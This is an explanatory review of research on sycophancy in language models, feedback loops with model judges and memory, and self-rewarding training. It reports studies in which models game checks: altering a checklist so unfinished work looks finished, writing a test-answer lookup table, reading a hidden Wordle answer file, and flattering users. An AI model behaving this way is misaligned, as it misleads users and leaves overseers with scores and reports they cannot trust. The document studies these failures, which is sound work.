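Many researchers have blamed human preferences for sycophancy without checking how sycophantic models were before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers to users' requests, and preference training teaches it from pairs of better and worse answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

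The team gave every copy three tests. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often it sides with a view the user has stated, where 50 per cent is neutral. The advice test measures how often it validates people's feelings, accepts their assumptions or avoids direct guidance.

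| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
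| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of the score after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons (by 4.2 points on average), lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The largest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in OLMo 3's last stage, which followed preference training.

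The figure of 92 per cent slightly understates the contribution of preferences. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, which rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent. Measured from the neutral score of 50, the model's lean towards the user grew from 34.8 to 42 points, an increase of about a fifth.

Some habits changed more than the averages did. One part of the advice test used forum posts in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of these authors that OLMo 3 validated from 74 to 88 per cent, but the model also accepted their account of the situation less often. Validation is close to what ChatGPT's users complained about in April 2025. However, validation fell by 10 percentage points in SmolLM3 and by 4 or 5 in Tülu 3. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce validation, depending on the data and method.

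Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference data triggered it to a similar degree, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that triggered it most strongly in each model were all fine-tuning datasets. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a dataset can trigger the pattern without having caused the behaviour. The preferred answers also triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data leaned towards sycophancy too.

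The study's most important limitation is that leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizeable share of the fine-tuning examples. Human ratings might have made the commercial models agreeable, and the small models might then have copied the habit from their answers. Studying the small models alone would make the habit appear to come from fine-tuning, even if it began with ratings. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the companies keep their training recipes secret.

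An early origin is also compatible with a wrong reward, because earlier training may introduce sycophancy that the reward later makes more common. In the formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training can only change how often a model gives answers that the starting model already sometimes gives. With the same scaled advantage of 0.5, a model that agrees with false beliefs 1 per cent of the time would rise to only 1.6 per cent, while one that starts at 20 per cent would rise to 29 per cent.

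### Two other attempts to trace it

A month earlier, Yao, Parihar and colleagues had concluded in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 copies of models from different stages of training. Some prompts included a claim, for example that a professor had said the answer was B. In other cases, the user objected after the model answered.

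The method separates how far a claim moves a model from how strongly the model favoured its original answer. If a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong answer, a model whose original answer led by 1 will switch, but one whose answer led by 4 will not, even though the claim influenced both equally. Training after pretraining increased this lead in all the models, so counting changed answers can make them look less sycophantic than they are.

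Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Most gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, for instance, and later training rarely reversed such rankings. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the pretrained and released models gave the same ranking in 196 of 200 cases.

The results were different when the user pushed back with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every later version gave them up more often. This increase had already appeared after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and added to it in OLMo 2.

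This seems to contradict the high pushback scores that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models, but the two teams challenged the models differently. In the pushback test, the user always named a wrong answer and usually backed it with false credentials or invented evidence. Half the time, the user did this before the model had answered. Yao and colleagues also found that some pretrained models yielded when the user named an alternative. The pretrained model used to build Tülu 3 switched about half its answers. Whether sycophancy appears before preference training thus depends partly on which kind is tested.

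In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers compared answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

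Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so cases where the user is wrong are more informative. For false claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, as people who rate ChatGPT do, so its large gap fits the conjecture about prompt authors. But the collections also differ in their instructions, their participants and the claims people made, and any of these could explain the larger gap in Chatbot Arena.

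A weak preference for agreement could still have a large effect, because the formula multiplies the reward by β, the strength of training. An advantage a tenth as large has the same effect if β is ten times as large.

The Meta team trained a small Llama model with another language model as the judge, rather than on these human judgments. They gave the judge written criteria based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with criteria that favoured the value and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. The copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately more often than the others, and the gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

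The criteria never changed, so this is a case of sycophancy growing under a fixed reward. But the effect was small, even though the team picked values because they were likely to produce it. Of twenty values chosen at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less.

The same paper points to a cause that requires no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, much as a chatbot's memory might. Across 14 finished models, this raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI's April update also changed when ChatGPT saved memories, so those memories may have caused some of the extra flattery. But the profiles in the experiment were artificial, and their effect weakened when a long conversation followed them.

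### None of these models learned from its own users

None of the three papers follows a model as it learns from its live users, so they offer little direct evidence about thumbs ratings. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed, published sets of preference pairs. Yao and colleagues compared copies that developers had already released, and the Meta team used a language model as the judge.

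They therefore weaken the general claim that sycophancy must come from human preferences, but cannot rule out that cause for GPT-4o. OpenAI's case is closer to Meta's experiment with heart reactions, in which a single round of training made the assistant warmer.

An early origin also explains the level of sycophancy better than a sudden change in it. Users noticed a difference almost as soon as OpenAI released the April version, and OpenAI considered the March version more balanced. If both versions came from the same pretrained model, something later in training must have caused the difference. It could have been fine-tuning, since OpenAI did not say at which stage it added fresher data. But user feedback was the only change OpenAI specifically described as favouring agreeable answers.

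### What the public record supports

To detect a self-reinforcing loop, an engineer would check whether the system's output changes its next training signal, whether growth stops when that signal is held fixed, and whether runs that differ only by chance end with very different results.

GPT-4o probably passes the first check, at least weakly, because users' reactions influenced how OpenAI trained later versions and which candidate it released in April. Neither fact shows that earlier flattery made later ratings favour flattery more.

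Nobody outside OpenAI can test for a loop by freezing the signal and retraining the model, but the timing favours a simpler explanation. Only four weeks separated the March and April versions, which is not long for hundreds of millions of people to change their tastes. OpenAI altered the reward during that time, and this manual change could produce the jump even if users would have rated every answer the same as before.

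The evidence on chance differences is indirect. OpenAI trained many candidates for the April update but has not published how sycophantic each one was. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier research that found sycophancy in five different assistants, and all three of the open models that Yang and colleagues studied were sycophantic too. When models from separate developers share a fault, a common cause is more likely than a chance difference amplified by a loop. But a common cause doesn't rule out a loop, which can also amplify a real advantage in every run, and the cases may not be independent, because developers train on answers from one another's models.

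A wrong reward is therefore the best-supported explanation of the jump in sycophancy in April 2025. It requires only that users sometimes prefer agreement, which has good experimental support, and that OpenAI gave their reactions more influence, which it has said it did. An older tendency probably explains part of the earlier sycophancy, but the evidence for that comes from much smaller models with different training.

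A loop is still possible, mainly as an explanation for the slower drift before April. The record shows a path from the model's outputs back into its training and a plausible way for the company's decisions to strengthen that path, but it contains no measurement of a growing advantage. GPT-4o is therefore not a confirmed case of the self-reinforcement that the 2016 paper described.

OpenAI's announced remedy also treats the problem mainly as a wrong reward. In its first post, the company said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if flattery pleases people only briefly. But if people who dislike flattery leave and those who enjoy it stay, long-term satisfaction among the remaining users could also favour flattery.

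### Which records would decide it

The most direct test would use the reward models from successive GPT-4o updates. OpenAI could have each one score the same set of flattering and candid answers, then multiply the difference in scores between the two kinds of answer by the weight that reward model had in training. If flattery's advantage grew from one update to the next, investigators could ask whether users' ratings had changed or OpenAI had raised the weight, and whether it raised the weight because earlier updates had succeeded. If the advantage stayed level until April and then jumped, it would be hard to argue that a loop caused the failure.

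OpenAI could also retrain the April version using only ratings of answers from much older models. If the retrained model were just as sycophantic, the April failure would not have depended on ratings of a model that was already agreeable. To test for an older tendency, the company could measure sycophancy in each update before and after reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues did for the open models.

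OpenAI could find out whether sycophancy rose gradually or all at once by running a test it already has on every version of GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported that sycophantic answers on this test fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. To explain a gradual rise, OpenAI would also need the reward models' scores, because a feedback loop and a fixed reward can both produce one.

In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded documents on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If investigators obtain the retention records, they could learn whether people who gave flattering answers a thumbs-down were more likely to stop using ChatGPT, and how much their leaving changed the remaining ratings.

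## What happens when a running model optimises against outside feedback?

The chatbot loops described so far work through training, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). A model can also adapt within a single task without changing its weights. It acts, receives a score or comment, and tries again with that feedback in its context, the text it reads before each answer.

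Suppose one language model, the writer, is revising a college application essay to get a higher score from a second model, the judge, which has a list of criteria. The writer produces a draft, and the judge gives it 6 out of 10 and recommends more vivid detail. A program adds the draft, score and advice to the writer's context, and the writer produces a more vivid draft, which gets a 7. This loop has the same four parts as the advertising loop, but its update adds text instead of changing type sizes.

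If the judge scores vivid detail higher than human readers would, the essay may become overwrought while its score rises. But this cycle isn't necessarily self-reinforcing. If the judge would give the same draft the same score in round five as in round one, the judge is fixed, and the writer is only searching for drafts it overrates.

### Essays that please the judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran this cycle for five rounds on 23 real application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, wrote the revisions and judged them. The team also hired people with humanities backgrounds to rate every version by the same criteria. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

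With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

The team had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing its history, and its scores stayed close to the human raters' scores. The same model therefore scored the same essays higher when it had read the exchange that produced them. The judge's standard had shifted, so a writer exploiting a fixed judge can't fully explain the higher scores.

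The shift depended on whether the writer and judge were given the same history. Each was given either one or three previous rounds. When both got the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model misinterpret the criteria in the same way when given the same text, but they did not test pairs of different models.

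The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge's scores can be inflated even without repeated revision. Model judges picked the best of 16 answers to programming problems, and software tests then checked the answers. Some judges accepted far too many wrong answers. When one word was changed to make the instructions more lenient, judges from two model families went from rejecting too many answers to accepting too many. Having a judge commit to its own solution first reduced the inflation, but only if the judge could solve the problem.

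A judge's mistakes affect the result more often when it picks from many answers, because rare answers have more chances to appear. Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the judge rate it above the others, so the judge picks a flawed answer whenever one appears. The chance of ending up with a flawed answer is 1 per cent when the model writes one answer, 15 per cent when it writes 16 and 63 per cent when it writes 100, although neither the model nor the judge has changed.

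### Learning from low scores

Over repeated attempts, a model can also show behaviour that it almost never shows in a single answer. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again.

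GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 per cent of 512 runs with reflection. Among the other models, the rate rose from just above zero in separate attempts to as much as 97 per cent with reflection. Separate attempts all start from the same prompt, whereas a model that reflects starts its next attempt with evidence that an honest answer earned a low score.

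These figures do not show that gaming led to more gaming, because each run stopped at its first success and the researchers counted the share of runs that had succeeded so far, which can only rise. The set-up also overstates the danger in ordinary tasks, where an honest attempt can usually earn a good score. In the most serious task, models had a chance to edit their own reward function, but reflection alone never led them to do it.

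A system can retain what it learns this way beyond a single conversation if the lesson goes into a stored prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated prompt optimiser whose judge favoured certain keywords. The optimiser exploited this by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a change of this kind raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Such a shortcut affects every later answer that uses the prompt, but engineers can read the prompt and restore the old version.

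### Code agents and hidden scores

The largest study of this kind of search is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran the study and reprint it in *SpecBench*. They had agents built on three leading models try to improve programs over 100 steps, editing the code and seeing a score at each step. They hid a second, more realistic score from the agents, and counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden one did not.

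| | Programs for graphics chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 | 10 |
| Score the agent saw | Speed of the program on its own | Results on a limited set of cases |
| Hidden score | Speed of training a whole model with it | Results on the full set of cases |
| Improved only the visible score | 73.8% | 46.8% |

On the graphics-chip tasks, the gap between success rates on the visible and hidden scores grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The researchers think most of the real improvements come in the early steps, and that later steps increasingly select programs that exploit the visible score.

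"Reward hacking" is a broad label here. A program that runs faster on its own but does not speed up the whole system may be honest work that failed to transfer. In *SpecBench*, a later set of 30 large programming tasks, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that passed their separate tests but did not work together.

One of the rare exploits shows how the search can select a worse program. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and looked up their answers in a 2,900-line table. The second program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

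In the ICLR study, the researchers had agents review their own work for signs of hacking each time the visible score improved. This reduced the hacking rate from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics-chip tasks but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on the algorithms.

Hacking can also fall over many rounds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one agent rewrote another's code 99 times over eight days. The researchers kept a rewrite only if the new version's solutions scored better on data that version never saw. On a separate set of 38 tests, the number hacked fell from 21 (55 per cent) to 12 (32 per cent). These figures come from a single run, and the researchers do not know which rewrites caused the fall. But the result suggests that the score used to select rewrites matters more than the number of rounds.

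### What long chats and stored memory add

In an ordinary chat, the feedback is often just what the user has said. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models to judge ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had blamed the person who posted. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not even hint that this person had done something wrong.

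Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the full conversations raised its sycophancy rate by 12 percentage points, while giving it a short profile based on them raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for some of the difference between the two conditions.

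Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a similar pattern in three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. These systems extract short notes from old conversations and insert them into new ones. Language models wrote the test conversations, in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 then switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one.

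| What GPT-5.2 saw | Science questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes seem to do more damage than the full conversation because they keep the user's belief and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user or objected. Sycophancy fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the correction, since the notes could then record the change of mind. Memory also helped when the user had been right, correcting most of the models' initial mistakes on moral questions.

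The content of the context affects inappropriate agreement more than its length does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user increased such agreement, and they also tested long conversations without a profile. Conversations that revealed someone's personality and views raised it by about 2 percentage points, even when they came from someone other than the user. A long technical conversation lowered it by 1.45 points. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that can lead a model to agree: strong beliefs, details of the user's identity, and claims of expertise.

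All of these experiments tested how a fixed history affects a new answer. To form a loop, the answer would also have to change the history, for example by producing a note that made the next answer more agreeable, or by strengthening the user's belief.

### Which of these loops feed themselves?

Wahi distinguishes between selecting answers with a fixed scorer, repeatedly revising a system against a fixed judge, and changing the judge along with the system. Most of the evidence so far concerns a fixed scorer or judge. The rule for the code agents' visible score, for example, was the same at step 100 as at step 10. The growing gap therefore resembles the one that appears when a model slowly learns to exploit a wrong fixed reward, although an agent that builds on its earlier exploits may find them hard to abandon.

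In the essay experiment, the judge's standard shifted with the output, which is one way a feedback loop can form. But the judge's scores eventually levelled off, and the experiment did not test whether a small early inflation in scores led to a larger one later.

Another way is through the model's own record. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in context. The answer was hidden in a file the models could find. Three of the five models read the file in some runs, often only after several games. Once a model had read it, it almost always read it again, a behaviour the researchers call "addictive".

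This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing self-reinforcement within a context, but a simpler explanation is that once a model has found the file, it no longer has to search for it. With only 20 runs per model, part of the pattern may also come from differences between runs, if some were more likely to lead to cheating from the start. A better test would give the model the same information about the file in every run and vary only whether the record showed it cheating before.

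*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop through stored memory. A customer service agent gives a refund, the customer leaves a high rating, and the agent saves the case as a success. When the next customer complains, the agent consults its past successes and offers another refund, perhaps without being asked. The researchers wrote 40 sets of past cases for sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a tempting shortcut. Leading models took the shortcut, against the interests of the user or the business, more than 60 per cent of the time. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the result shows that a skewed record can influence an agent, but not that an agent's own record would become more skewed.

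Whether the loop gain exceeds one depends on how the agent uses its memory. Suppose the agent copies a past success chosen at random. If refunds and other solutions earn high ratings equally often, the memory behaves like Pólya's urn, which preserves a lead gained by early luck but doesn't enlarge it. If refunds earn high ratings more often, they gradually take over, but only because the ratings favour them from the start. The loop gain exceeds one only if the agent chooses the most common solution more often than its share of the memory, for example by always copying the majority.

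### Why tests on single answers miss the problem

Most safety tests of chatbots give a model one prompt, with no history, and score one answer. Even an accurate test of this kind can miss what happens over successive attempts. GPT-4o mini showed no gaming in 10,000 separate attempts, which is good evidence that its rate of gaming on a first attempt was below about 0.03 per cent. But the test didn't measure what the model would do after seeing several low scores.

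A single-answer test also misses the effects of changes in the context. Without any earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 almost never gave in to the user's view on the moral questions, so such a test would not have revealed the effect of the memory notes. In the Wordle experiment, a test that stopped after the first game would have missed many of the runs in which a model later read the hidden file.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model changes as context builds up by comparing its answers to the same questions before and after. It also checks the model's actions as well as its stated beliefs. To find out whether a change reinforces itself, testers could also freeze the memory in one copy of the system and check whether a second copy, which keeps adding to its memory, moves steadily away from the first.

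## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, the same model wrote and judged the essays, but nobody trained it on the results. If a developer trains a model on its own judgments, the feedback loop is as direct as possible, because every update changes both the answers and the reward. Self-reward is attractive because it needs no human raters or answer key, but it also leaves nobody outside the loop whose reactions could correct it.

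### One model as writer and judge

Meta and New York University researchers tried this with Llama 2 70B, a large open model of the time. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. Each round of self-reward then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
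3. The same model grades each answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, and training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely.

The updated model both writes and judges the responses in the next round. The paper counts the starting model as the first of three iterations, so only two rounds used self-reward.

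| Measure | Starting model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole rankings identical to people's | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers given full marks that people also ranked top | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

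The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of grading, as the team had hoped. But two of the judging measures had stopped improving by the second round, and the model's win rate on mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

The answers also became longer, by 42 per cent in the first round and 64 per cent in the second. The faster growth in the second round is consistent with a self-reinforcing habit, but that round also used nearly twice as many training pairs. Model judges tend to prefer long answers, so length may explain some of the wins. The team also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round, so the loop was not completely closed.

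A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own grading. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its developers introduced it because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. They also had to explicitly counter the preference for longer answers.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Mathematics problems allow a simpler kind of self-reward, because a program can compare the final answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times. Their program treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it and 0 to the rest.

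With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. Its score on a test of graduate-level science slipped from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

Whether voting helps on a given question depends on which answer is already ahead. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question. If training has its full effect in each round, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* With a constant of e^0.5, or about 1.65, the share of correct answers changes as follows:

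| Round | 60% of answers correct at the start | 60% of answers wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

The rule amplifies whichever answer is already most common. Chance matters most at the start, when the majority is small. If the program took its vote from only eight answers, the correct answer in the second case would win the first vote about 17 per cent of the time, even though it is in the minority. Once one answer has a secure majority, the reward for that question hardly changes, and training continues as if that answer were in the answer key.

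He and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it had initially favoured, right or wrong.

This makes the large gains on AIME puzzling, since the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of the problems at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 per cent of the rewards were nevertheless correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer too, and so correctly received a zero. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because on a question with a wrong majority, every reward of 1 still goes to a wrong answer and any correct answer gets a zero.

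A better explanation may be that training on one question teaches habits that help with others. He and colleagues trained copies of a model on six problems where the highest-reward answers were mostly wrong. Yet the copies began to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong.

One such habit may be finishing an answer within the length limit. Before training, the smallest model in the voting study solved 26 per cent of the easiest problems in one collection but 33 per cent of the second-hardest group, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. Many of its answers probably rambled until they reached the limit of 3,072 tokens. Training shortened its answers to the easiest problems from about 2,300 tokens to 600, and its accuracy on them rose to 71 per cent.

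### Rewarding confidence

A model can also earn a reward for being confident, which removes the need to compare final answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their version Intuitor. It measures what they call self-certainty:

self-certainty = the average of KL(U ‖ p) over all tokens in the answer

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The score is zero if the model gives every token the same probability, and it rises as the model gives more tokens a probability near zero.

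The team used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a separate set rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for a version trained with the answer key. Although the training did not include programming, Intuitor also raised the model's score on a programming test from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training with the answer key lowered it slightly.

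In theory, rewarding confidence can create a stronger loop than voting. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models self-reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. In the formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ideal training multiplies an answer's probability p by exp(βr). If the reward r is log p, this factor is p^β, and the new probability is proportional to

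p^(1 + β)

The log-odds between two answers therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β in every round that starts from the latest model. This factor is the loop gain, and it is above one however weak the training is. With β = 0.5, the model's most likely answer pulls ahead exactly as the leading ad did at k = 1.5. Real confidence rewards are more complicated than log p, but they also increase with the model's confidence.

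### Early gains, then decline

Intuitor's score on the mathematics test was already 61.8 per cent after ten training steps, slightly higher than its final score. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same collection of problems, also with self-certainty as the reward, and followed it for longer. They also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

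| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came almost entirely from putting its answers in the right format. Before training, it found the right answer to 291 problems, but 31 of those answers didn't count because they were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it found 289, all but one in the right format. By step 40 it found only 261. The instruction-following model had less to learn about format, which may be why it got worse from the start.

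Zhang and colleagues give an example of how confidence first helps and then harms. They asked another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another. The untrained model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached its length limit. After 40 steps of training with a similar reward, the model found the correct remainder and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the terms incorrectly and confidently answered −5x + 3. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" also became rarer during training.

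All three attempts were at the same problem, so its difficulty cannot explain the change.

The mathematics model was still improving at step 80, but the experiment may have ended too soon. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the same model collapsed after about 200 steps of training on self-certainty. It remained stable with voting, but every other model in the comparison eventually failed with both rewards.

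Voting usually takes longer to fail. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the model's reward jumped.

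He and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by adjusting the KL penalty, the number of answers per vote and other settings. Even with the most stable combination, a small model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about how long a leading model could train before collapsing.

### One answer to every question

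By step 1,200, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained was answering "1" to every problem, usually beside a few meaningless words. An answer was rewarded if it matched the majority of the model's answers to the same question, so giving the same answer every time earned full reward regardless of the question.

Other self-rewards have different shortcuts, as He and colleagues found when they compared five of them.

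| Reward | An easy way to raise it | What collapse looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Always give the same final answer | Gradual decline, then one answer to everything |
| Probability of the whole answer | Write less | Very short answers |
| Low average uncertainty per token | Repeat predictable words | Long, repetitive answers |

The second shortcut is to give short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35 per cent, while a 100-token answer has one of about 0.003 per cent. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this advantage but encourages padding.

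The damage can be narrower than it appears from the scores. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained by voting performed about as well on programming and general knowledge after the collapse as before it. Their reasoning stayed mostly orderly, and only the final answer was wrong. Rewarding confidence did more harm to performance on other tasks because it concentrated the model's probability on a few tokens.

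### Is the changing reward to blame?

Shafayat and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the reward signal, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-4o. They had the original model vote on every problem once, before training, and used those votes as a permanent answer key. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved when the model kept voting during training. Many of the frozen answers must have been wrong, so wrong answers alone do not explain the collapse, which also required that the model be able to change the answer key.

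This is stronger evidence of a self-reinforcing loop than any in the chatbot cases. When the model starts giving the same answer to a few questions, that answer gets more votes, and training makes the model more likely to give it on other questions too. If the answer key were frozen using the original model's votes, answering "1" to everything would earn a reward only on problems where that model had voted for 1.

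Freezing the signal had the opposite effect on Intuitor. When a fixed copy of the original model scored confidence, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its average confidence score, but its accuracy collapsed. The problem did not occur during the experiment when the scorer changed with the model.

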